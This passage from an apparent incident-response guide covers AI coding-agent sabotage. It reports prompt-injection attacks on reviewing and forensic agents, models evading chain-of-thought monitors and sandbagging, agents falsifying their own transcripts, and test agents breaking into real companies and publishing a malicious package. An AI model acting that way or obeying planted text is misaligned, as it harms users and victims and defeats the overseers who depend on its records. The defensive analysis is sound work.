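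These models read whole files, which is harder than judging a small change. Gong and colleagues' reviewers rejected none of the developers' genuine fixes in 198 reviews. But these were finished fixes for only 33 vulnerabilities, so the result is weak evidence about everyday work. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Melo and colleagues measured false alarms.

Datadog reports better figures for its own scanner, which uses a language model to screen each pull request and a second check to investigate anything suspicious. On 690 test changes, the second check cut false alarms from 17 to none and raised accuracy to 99.86%. With no false alarms, the one remaining error must have been a malicious change that the scanner missed. Datadog also says that a version running on the company's own projects has a false alarm rate of 0.03% and detected every malicious commit in a collection of known npm attacks.

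Nobody outside the company appears to have verified these numbers. A program that steals passwords may also be easier to identify as malicious than a missing permission check, because the program has no honest purpose, while the missing check could be a mistake. A scanner that reliably finds such programs could still miss a permission check that was left out on purpose.

### When the reviewer runs the attacker's code

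On 8 July 2026, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, published a demonstration of how a project's author could take control of a user's machine when the user asked an agent to check the unfamiliar project for security problems. Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov planted instructions in the project's ordinary-looking files. The agent treated the instructions as part of its task and ran a harmful program included in the project.

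According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, the attack worked on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5. It needed no unusual settings or added tools. The agents were in a mode that lets them run commands they judge safe without asking a person, and they wrongly judged the attack's command safe. More capable models sometimes noticed something wrong but ran the program anyway.

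This proof of concept shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes another demonstration, in which an agent exposed its user by following a project's documented setup step.

The AI Now Institute concludes that agents are unsuitable for cyber defence in sensitive settings and that limiting their freedom won't fully solve the problem. It also considers human approval an insufficient safeguard, because people under time pressure tend to approve whatever the agent asks. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI told Infosecurity Magazine that the fault lies in letting a single agent read untrusted text, run commands and access a sensitive machine. He recommends separating those powers.

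For a responder, separation could mean the following:

- **A disposable machine.** It holds a copy of the code but no passwords, original evidence or memory from other sessions, and the team deletes it afterwards.
- **Almost no network access.** An agent that uses a hosted model has to reach the provider, but the firewall can block everything else. Tenable found that Mini Shai-Hulud disguised its control server as Anthropic's API, so a proxy should also check the connections that the firewall allows.
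- **Separate reading and running.** One agent reads the code without being able to execute anything. If a test is necessary, it runs on a second disposable machine.
- **An untrusted report.** Someone checks each finding against the code, and no other program acts on the report automatically.

Banning execution would make the review safer but less effective. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Opus 4.8 caught about 70% of the flaws modelled on real fixes when it only read the code, and 94% when it also ran code. Isolation lets the agent run code while limiting the damage a hostile program can do. But it doesn't stop planted text from influencing the agent's verdict, so the agent finding nothing malicious isn't enough to clear the code.

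## Can the session log be trusted?

The finding that session B wrote the three harmful lines in `auth.py` assumed that the logs were complete and unaltered, and a responder has to test both assumptions. Even if they are correct, the model's stated reasoning in the log may not reflect what drove the agent's actions.

### Missing entries

Some gaps are visible in the log itself. Each tool call should have a result, so a call without one suggests that the session crashed or that an entry is missing. If the agent quotes an issue that the log doesn't show it opening, the text may have come from a subagent or from a part of the session before compaction.

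A missing session is harder to notice. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers studied the attack at OpenAI's offices. They planned a two-day visit but returned twice, first to ask how OpenAI had compiled the data it gave them. After their second report pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts. The researchers eventually had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. A small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing, partly because the agents had also communicated outside their main message board.

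Anyone who receives logs from another company can ask how that company selected them. The responder can compare the logs with a list of sessions from a different source, such as the model provider's usage records.

Gaps in the session log weaken negative findings the most. Even if no other logged session edited a file, a missing session may have.

### Altered entries

A local log is often an ordinary file that the user's account can write to, because the agent's software runs under that account and has to add entries. Dana, or malware running under her account, could therefore edit session B's log. The agent's commands usually have the same permissions, so the agent could edit the log too unless a sandbox restricts them. The file's modification date is little help in detecting edits, since the software changes it with every new entry and the user can reset it.

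METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts and had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

Hashing the log files at collection cannot reveal earlier changes. To make those changes detectable, the software has to protect the log while writing it, for example with a hash chain.

### How a hash chain works

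A hash chain gives each record a code that depends on both the record and the previous code:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record(i))

H is a cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256. It turns any input into a code of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different input that gives the same code. The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0). Git links its commits in a similar way, because each commit's ID depends on its parent's ID.

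Here are three records from session B with invented, shortened codes:

| i | record(i) | Previous code, h(i−1) | New code, h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15:12:30, fetch issue 88 | `0000` | `a41c` |
| 2 | 15:13:47, search for `X-Probe-Key` | `a41c` | `7be0` |
| 3 | 15:18:11, edit `auth.py` | `7be0` | `d952` |

Suppose someone hides the suspicious search by changing record 2 to a search for `cache`. When the responder recalculates h(2), the result is `19f3` instead of the stored `7be0`. If the forger replaces the stored code with `19f3`, record 3 no longer matches, because its code depends on `7be0`. Deleting record 2, inserting a new record before record 3 or swapping two records also breaks the chain.

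But H is public, so a forger who can write to the log can recalculate every code from record 2 onward. The new chain is consistent but ends in a different code, perhaps `60aa`. The responder can detect the forgery only by comparing that code with a copy of `d952` that the forger couldn't change. To keep such a copy, the software could send each new code to a server that accepts additions but doesn't let the developer's account edit or delete old entries.

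**Someone can cut off the end of the log without recalculating any codes.** Without record 3, the first two codes still match, and session B looks as if it stopped at 15:13:47 without editing anything. An outside copy of `d952` would show that something was missing, but not what was in it. If the server had last received a code at 15:14, its copy would be `7be0`, which matches the shortened log. The software therefore has to send codes often, and the responder should check when it last sent one.

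A record that was false when it was written passes every check. If the software logged call 6 as an edit to `cache.py` when the call changed `auth.py`, h(3) would be the correct code for the false record, and the outside copy would match it.

If exported telemetry comes from the agent's own software and that software misreported an action, the error may appear in both the transcript and the employer's copy.

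### The model's stated reasoning

Many session logs include the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works out what to do next. Providers may return only a summary of this text, as AISI warned about its August analysis, so a quotation from the log may not be in the model's own words.

The problem remains even with the full text. In AISI's follow-up, which used unredacted transcripts, Mythos 5 still often attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. Järviniemi and colleagues saw similar results in other providers' models, although the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

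When Anthropic investigated incidents in its own tests, including one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, it found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. So if an agent's reasoning describes its target as simulated, the responder knows how the agent justified the action, but that may not be why the agent took it.

Some newer models also reveal less in their reasoning. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal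 monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks set by the company. In one evaluation from the system card, OpenAI's detailed report on the model, telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, according to a passage quoted by Gizmodo.

OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text, and its alignment tests suggest that Astra breaks safety and security rules less often than its predecessor. These are good reasons not to assume that Astra conceals its aims in everyday coding. But the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decline in OpenAI's standard evaluations and describes tests in which nobody tried to change what the monitor saw. So the decline may not be limited to cases where someone tells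 the model to hide its reasoning.

Even a perfectly preserved session log would lack any reasoning that a model never wrote down. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's new design carries out some reasoning steps without expressing them in natural language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues objected that news coverage had caused undue alarm, because the company had limited its use of the design.

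An agent can be less candid in its messages to the user than in its reasoning. AISI found that Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, was significantly more likely than Opus 4.6 to produce output that was misleading compared with its chain of thought. Opus 4.7 didn't appear to do this. If the log contains the agent's reasoning, the responder should compare the closing message with it as well as with the tool calls.

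I would give an incriminating statement in the reasoning more weight than an innocent one, because the tests above suggest that models are more likely to leave out a harmful aim than to invent one. The agent's actions still have to support the statement. If session B's reasoning before call 4 mentioned the comment on issue 88, the search for `X-Probe-Key` and the later edit would both be consistent with it. If the reasoning mentioned only caching, the responder would still have to explain why the agent searched for that header. AgentTracer might then miss the connection to the comment, because it relies on recorded reasoning to link some steps.

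In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now". He was talking about catching misbehaviour in general, but a responder who wants to know what an agent did, rather than why, can also use records that the agent's software didn't write.

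### Testing the log against other records

Security software on a laptop can record which programs ran, which files they changed and which servers they contacted. If it runs with higher privileges than the user and sends its records to another machine, an agent or intruder with only the user's permissions can't easily change those records.

Elastic, which makes security software, used such records to rebuild a Claude Code session on a developer's Mac. Its analysts found the activity of 23 July 2026 by two routes: one started from the poor reputation of a domain that the machine had contacted, and the other from a group of alerts about suspicious behaviour. Process, network and file events showed this sequence:

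1. Claude Code ran with an option that reduced the number of actions a person had to approve.
2. A command shell under Claude Code tried a website's login page until it responded, then sent a username and password and downloaded a summary of spending.
3. The session opened a tunnel, which made a program on the laptop reachable from the internet.
4. It installed LaunchAgents, macOS settings that start programs automatically, to keep the tunnel running and check that it still worked.

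This could be an intrusion or a developer using an agent to run a private dashboard remotely, and Elastic leaves both possibilities open. The tunnel services have ordinary uses as well as criminal ones, and the Cyrillic script in some status messages doesn't settle the question either.

The session log could help, because it should contain the request that led to these commands. Elastic reconstructed the activity from endpoint records and doesn't describe comparing them with that log. The endpoint records showed the tunnel program contacting its service but not the full command that started it, so Elastic had to reconstruct a typical one.

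An event from two days earlier shows how such a comparison could work. The standard utility `cat`, rather than the Claude process, had written to Claude Code's memory file for a project. Elastic suggests that the agent may have updated its own memory through a terminal command. If so, the session log should contain a matching tool call at that time. If it doesn't, a person or another program may have written the text, or the log may be incomplete. The explanation matters because planted text in that file could influence later sessions.

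For the invented project `shop`, a responder could compare these records:

| Log entry | Independent record | What a match leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Session B fetches issue 88 at 15:12 | A network connection to GitHub | Which page it fetched, if the connection was encrypted |
| Session B edits `auth.py` at 15:18 | A change to the file by the agent's process | Which lines changed, unless the security software saved a copy |
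| Session A runs `git commit -a` at 16:20 | Git starting under the agent's process | Who wrote the changes in the commit |
| An agent pushes the commit | GitHub's record of the push | Whether the account's owner approved it |

The responder should check the session log against the security software's records, and those records against the log. A log entry with no matching event may be false, and an event with no matching log entry may mean that a log entry was deleted. Before drawing either conclusion, the responder should check that the security software was running, that it records this type of event and that the clocks agree.

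Some unmatched events are also normal. Elastic gives the example of a command that prints Claude Code's login token from the Mac's password store, which is documented behaviour even though it looks like theft. Running the same version of Claude Code on a clean machine would show which background commands to expect.

### Instructions planted for an AI examiner

Investigators increasingly need AI to review all the evidence. METR had to delegate much of its analysis of the Hugging Face transcripts to what it called "often-unreliable AI agents". An AI examiner can make errors, and when it reads the log of a prompt injection attack, it may follow the planted instruction.

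*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the danger with copies of computer disks that the team had filled with invented evidence. A small open model, gemma-4-12b, examined the disks through Autopsy, a digital forensics program, with read-only access to the case. The team planted notes in plain text, without hiding them, and ran three experiments.

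The disk contained two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note that imitated the output of an image classifier. The note told the reader to disregard the label "rhinoceros" and record the animals as triceratops. When the examiner asked whether the case contained any pictures classified as rhinos, the model changed its conclusion, answering that it currently didn't and citing the note. It couldn't check the photographs because the connection returned every file as text.

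**The model wrote a false report on the examiner's computer.** For this test, the team also gave the model a tool for saving files. A note on the disk claimed that the disk had a fault and that the examiner's procedure required the fault to be recorded before any findings. The note couldn't name the right folder because a suspect wouldn't know how the examiner's computer was set up. The model found the folder itself and saved a file there stating that all data from the disk was highly unreliable.

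**The model contacted an outside server.** The team had given it web access, and according to the note, the examiner had to register the review at a certain web address before reporting a result. The model considered whether this was an attack, then visited the address anyway. In a real case, that visit could alert a suspect to the investigation.

Each reported result comes from a single run, so the experiments show that the attacks are possible but not how often they work. In wider testing, each attack also succeeded on some other models, though the attacks succeeded less often on larger models. Sometimes an attack failed only because the model never opened the note. The team has not tested larger commercial models yet, and it used disks rather than session logs. Still, a session log can contain the same kind of text. For example, session B's log would contain the comment on issue 88.

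Human reviewers may miss these attacks because a model can receive text that a person doesn't see. White text on a white page is invisible to someone reading a PDF, but a model given the extracted text can read it. The HTML comment that the AISI agent hid in a GitHub issue worked the same way.

Breitinger and colleagues propose six defences:

- Give the model a tool that can save notes only in the case folder, with limits on how much it can write.
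- Let it see the images as well as the text about them.
- Plant a harmless test instruction before the examination to find out whether the system obeys it, and repeat the test during use.
- Grant only the permissions the work needs, isolate the model's software and make the evidence read-only.
- Mark all case material as untrusted data, preferably by having the software wrap every tool result in a clear boundary.
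- Block network access, except to local services that the examination requires.

They tested only the second. Once gemma-4-12b had access to the photographs, it reported that the note contradicted them, but the same change didn't stop the attack on the other model they tried. Blocking the network would stop the third attack outright. Permission prompts are weaker, because an examiner who tires of approving each action can allow all actions with one click.

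Restricting what the model can do protects the examiner's computer but not the conclusion. A model with read-only access can still follow an instruction in a note to leave out a file. Breitinger and colleagues therefore recommend treating its output as "a hypothesis to verify rather than a finding to report". If an AI examiner concluded that issue 88 was a routine complaint about slow logins, the responder would still need to open the raw result of call 3 and read every comment in it.

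## What else did the agent change, and how is it undone?

Any agent that worked on the invented project `shop` could have read issue 88, so session B may not be the only session that followed the planted comment. Session B may also have done more than edit `auth.py`. The responder needs a list of everything the attack reached before repairing the code, because one missed credential or settings file can let the attack start again.

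### Following the links from one session

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their logs would let them reconstruct an agent's instructions, tools, credentials, outside contacts, approvals and leftover files. For a coding agent, the search starts with the session's other tool calls:

| What the session touched | Where to look | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Commits and branches | Git commands in the log, GitHub's push records | Copies in forks and rebased branches |
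| Packages | Install and publish commands, dependency files | Packages that a dependency installed |
| Credentials | Files and settings the session read, accounts it used | Secrets that a program read inside a command |
| Messages | Issues, comments, pull requests and emails | Posts from accounts the agent created |
| Files for later sessions | Memory, rule files, hooks, scripts outside the project | Files that a program wrote without a tool call |

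It is safest to assume that every credential the session could read was stolen, since the log may not show what a program did with it.

The responder then looks for other sessions in which an agent read the same comment. Suppose a search for issue 88 finds session D, in which a colleague's agent tidied the issue list on 5 March. That agent changed no code, but it saved a memory note that monitoring probes with the header `X-Probe-Key` may skip the login check. On 9 March, the agent in session E loaded that note while building a refunds page and let requests with the header skip the login check there too.

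Session E never opened issue 88, so a search for the issue would miss the session. A search for the header's name finds it, but only because the name was still in the note. So the responder has to repeat the search from each newly found session, and from anything it left behind, until a round finds nothing new.

A worm makes this list grow much faster. Fogel reports that the malware Hades descends from put the same commit into five of one maintainer's repositories within 49 seconds. A responder who finds one such commit can search every repository the account could write to for the same files, message and push time. The planted settings start the malware whenever someone begins or resumes a Claude Code session in the project, and again after a compaction, so every session opened there since the commit counts as exposed, even if its requests were harmless.

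Hades could also add a build workflow that collected a project's secrets and then deleted the record of its own run, so the secrets may be compromised even if the list of workflow runs looks normal.

### Scanning every stored session

A team can't find an attack from a different source by following links. It has to scan all of its sessions, as two organisations did on a large scale in 2026. Both were looking for hacking by agents under test, but a company looking for sabotaged code would face the same problems.

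After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic looked for runs in which Claude had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents across six runs. In four of those runs, Claude attacked the same company.

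The first scan missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic later explained that the scan relied on an AI agent's search, which overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The scan therefore never examined that set, which included the transcript of this incident. Staff found the set in August while assembling transcripts for METR.

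Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs, subagents' logs and many tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude read those in the second stage. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

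Finding the four again is a useful but small test of the scan. The first stage could miss a run that reached the internet without leaving an address in its transcript. It would also be the wrong filter for code sabotage, since an agent can delete a permission check without contacting anything. To find sabotage, a company would need to filter for changes to login code, build workflows or agent settings.

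The second stage has a different weakness, because the text an AI reviewer reads can sway its judgment. Anthropic tested a separate monitor on the run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning, leaving only the tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

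Removing the reasoning doesn't always work, however. In another of the incidents, an internal research model eventually noted in its reasoning that it had harmed a real company. The monitor flagged that run only when the reasoning was included. If its budget allows, a team should scan each session both with and without the reasoning.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts before the incidents. Sampling works for common problems but is likely to miss rare ones. A random check of 1% of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six bad ones.

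AISI's search was smaller. Pignati (2026), in *Not an Isolated Case*, reports that AISI reviewed more than 212,000 messages from the 122 runs in the July exercise. The Hacker News reports that AISI has also scanned roughly 40,000 older samples containing almost four million messages, about 19 times as many. Pignati says this second search was still in progress in August and gives no findings. A scan modelled on what happened in July could miss older misbehaviour that took another form, and it can't recover actions the old transcripts didn't record.

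Other companies may find more breakouts once they look. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI widened its investigation after finding evidence of other breakouts.

NIST describes a paper on building such a scanner, which covers preparing the logs, designing the scanner, and repeatedly testing and improving it. The paper's case studies use Inspect Scout, an open-source program that AISI built with Meridian Labs. One simple way to test a scanner is to hide a few sessions with known sabotage among ordinary ones and count how many of them it finds.

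### Why most of the alarms are false

Suppose a company has 100,000 stored sessions, and 10 of them contain sabotage. Its scanner catches 90% of the sabotaged sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. These invented rates sound good, but the scanner would produce:

- 10 × 0.90 = 9 real alarms
- 99,990 × 0.01 = about 1,000 false alarms

Only 9 of the 1,009 alarms, or 0.9%, are real. The general formula is:

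share of alarms that are real = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of sessions that contain sabotage, s is the share of sabotaged sessions the scanner catches, and f is the share of clean sessions it wrongly flags. When p is tiny, false alarms far outnumber real ones unless f is tiny too. For half the alarms to be real in this example, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one clean session in 11,000.

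A second check helps. So does scanning only the sessions with a known link to the attack, because sabotage is far more common among them. Suppose 200 sessions read the comment on issue 88 or loaded something that came from it, and these include 8 of the 10 sabotaged sessions:

| What the company scans | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 sessions | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
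| All sessions, with a second check on each alarm | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| The 200 linked sessions, with one check | 7 | 2 | 79% |

The second row assumes that the second check is as accurate as the first and that their mistakes are independent. If both checks use similar models and read the same misleading reasoning, they may well miss the same sessions. The third row can't include the two sabotaged sessions that have no known link to the comment. It makes sense to begin with the linked sessions and then scan the rest.

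People tire of false alarms. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use too long. In the first row of the table, a reviewer would see more than 100 false alarms for every real one. Requiring a written reason for each dismissal would at least let someone else check the decision later.

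### Joining evidence from several organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to a test. This was an intrusion rather than code sabotage, but it shows that one organisation may not hold all the evidence. Hugging Face had its server logs, and OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, which METR's researchers examined. More records were on an outside computer that the agents had taken over and used as a base.

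A threat-intelligence team writing in SC Media says Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions between 9 and 13 July, using its own logs and agent logs recovered from that outside base. Hugging Face's first public statement, reposted by OODA Loop as *Security incident disclosure* (2026), says the company analysed the attack largely with its own AI.

The threat-intelligence team instead studied public Hugging Face repositories where the agents had stored their tools and stolen files. Two of these were open to anyone, and the team retrieved 510 of the 544 objects it listed there. The upload times cover 8 hours and 36 minutes of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. Within that shorter period, the team could partly reconstruct the attack command by command, though only part of the activity passed through the two repositories.

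Joining such records takes several steps:

1. Convert every time to UTC, and use an event that two logs both recorded, such as an upload, to measure how far their clocks differ.
2. Match entries by details they share, such as an access token, a file hash or a commit ID.
3. Merge entries that describe the same action, so that a command in the agent's log and its effect in the server's log don't count as two actions.
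4. Keep a note of where each entry came from, and mark the periods that only one source covers.

One stolen credential gave temporary access to an Amazon cloud account. According to SC Media, it dated from 18:01:45 UTC, reached a public repository two to three hours later and expired at 00:13. In the three to four hours before it expired, anyone who found the repository could have used it. Hugging Face's cloud logs might show that the credential was used during that time, but the logs alone couldn't establish that the agents had used it.

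Some of the stored files were working records from earlier runs, so an investigator would be wrong to attribute everything in the repositories to this attack. The team also found a change to a container image (a packaged copy of software and its settings) but couldn't determine what the change was for. A responder would need to treat that image as possibly sabotaged, even though the rest of the attack looked like theft.

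### Why the order of recovery matters

Response teams usually revoke stolen credentials early, but with the Hades worm, doing so could destroy the developer's files. Hades installs a background service that keeps checking whether the stolen GitHub token still works. If GitHub returns an error in the 400 range, as it does for a revoked token, the service deletes the user's home folder, including the session logs that Claude Code and Codex store there.

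Fogel recommends disconnecting the machine from the network, removing the malware's background services, and only then revoking the token. A second service checks for new commands every hour, so it has to be removed too. Disconnecting the machine is probably safer than blocking GitHub with a proxy, because some proxies answer blocked requests with an error in the same range. Hades can also copy itself to other machines over SSH, so revoking one token could set off the wiper on several computers.

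The thief can keep using the token from elsewhere until it is revoked, including during the roughly 72 hours that the wiper is active. If an attacker is already publishing packages with the token, a team that has copied the disk may decide to revoke it at once and risk losing the original files. The recommended order is sensible but may not suit every variant, because Fogel's team examined the malware without running it and relied on other researchers for much of its account.

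For most incidents, recovery can follow this order:

1. Preserve the evidence. Besides logs and commits, this includes the attacker's own repositories and packages, which can vanish quickly. Fogel's team copied a Hades repository about three days after the attacker's commit, and GitHub later removed the account.
2. Isolate the affected machines, stop the agent, and pause automated builds and releases. This can happen at the same time as the first step. Then remove hooks and background services that could restart the malware.
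3. Revoke every exposed credential and create new ones on a clean machine. The team should test that each old credential really fails, also from a clean machine, to avoid Cline's mistake of deleting the wrong one.
4. Revert the harmful changes on every branch that contains them.
5. Rebuild the software on a clean machine from a known good commit, without reusing files from earlier builds.
6. Check every package, installer and container image that the project has released since the first harmful change.
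7. Notify the people affected. Urgent warnings and legal deadlines can't wait for the other six steps.

In the `shop` example, `git revert c71d0e4` would create a new commit that removes all 40 lines the harmful commit added. That would close the backdoor but also delete the export feature from session A. Dana could restore the reviewed export code afterwards or, instead of reverting, delete only the three harmful lines by hand. Either way, the harmful commit stays in the history for investigators. The revert wouldn't change the refunds page from session E, and the memory note from session D could still lead another agent to add the header again.

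The last good commit appears to be `3be91c2`, Dana's login fix. Commit dates can be forged, so the team should use the push records to find everything that arrived after the attack began and review it before adding it back.

The responder can find the affected releases by running `git tag --contains c71d0e4`, which lists the tagged versions whose history includes the commit. This command won't find a version that received the same lines through a squash merge, so the responder should also search the released files for `X-Probe-Key`. If someone uploaded a package directly, as in the Cline case, the harmful change may not be in Git. Comparing the published package with a fresh build from the same source could reveal it, although some programs build slightly differently each time even when the source is unchanged.

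### What a revert leaves behind

Reverting a commit does not undo what the code did while it was running. The malicious package that Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. By then it had run on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to scan them for malware. According to Anthropic, the package sent the company's credentials to Claude, which used them to get into more of the company's systems. Removing the package did not revoke those credentials.

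The backdoor in `shop` could leave similar damage. Anyone who knew the header could have logged in as a customer, copied orders or changed a password. After the revert, that person might still be logged in. The team would have to:

- end every open login session
- search the web server's logs for the header, if the server recorded headers
- check for new accounts, changed passwords and unusual downloads since the release
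- restore altered data from a backup made before the first harmful login.

If the server didn't record headers, the team may never learn whether anyone used the backdoor. It would then be safer to assume that someone did, at least when deciding which passwords to reset and which customers to warn.

### Who has to be told

Users need to know which versions are affected, when they were available, how to check whether the code ran, and what to replace. Updating alone would not have been enough for anyone who had installed the PyPI package, because the new version wouldn't have recovered their stolen credentials.

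The hosting service can suspend accounts, remove packages and warn people the team can't identify. AISI told GitHub about its agents' activity before publishing its report. If the agent acted without an attacker's instruction, the model provider may want to investigate.

Victims often don't know that anything happened. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it could reach at first had noticed the activity. In an early notice, the team can say what it doesn't know yet. In the statement reposted by OODA Loop, Hugging Face confirmed that someone had accessed internal datasets and credentials, but it was still assessing whether this included customers' data.

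Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers that supply software or connected devices commercially in the EU to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to the authorities. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For a severe incident, a final report is due within a month of that notification. Manufacturers must also inform affected users.

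An incident counts as severe if, among other things, it has put or could put malicious code into a product or a user's systems. A sabotaged commit that reached a release would probably qualify. A commit that reviewers stopped is a less clear case. Volunteers' non-commercial projects generally fall outside these duties. The team should ask a lawyer on the first day, while it is still investigating.

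### How much of the log to share

A session log can help other victims because it can contain the planted text, the commands and the addresses the attacker used. It can also contain passwords, private source code, customer data and anything the developer typed. Even inside a company, a full scan exposes every employee's sessions to the responder, while a search for `X-Probe-Key` needs to show only the matching sessions.

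Sharing too little also causes problems, as with the names missing from AISI's technical report. Anthropic published a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI incident and withheld the others to protect the organisations its models had attacked. It gave METR much wider access under an agreement that also lets employees share confidential information, initially for eight weeks.

In most cases, it is suitable to publish the file hashes, package names, malicious addresses and affected versions, and to give the logs to an independent investigator under a confidentiality agreement. Redaction works best if the same secret always gets the same label, such as "token 1", so that a reader can follow it from one command to the next. Hashing an email address or other guessable text doesn't hide it, because anyone can hash likely guesses and compare the results.
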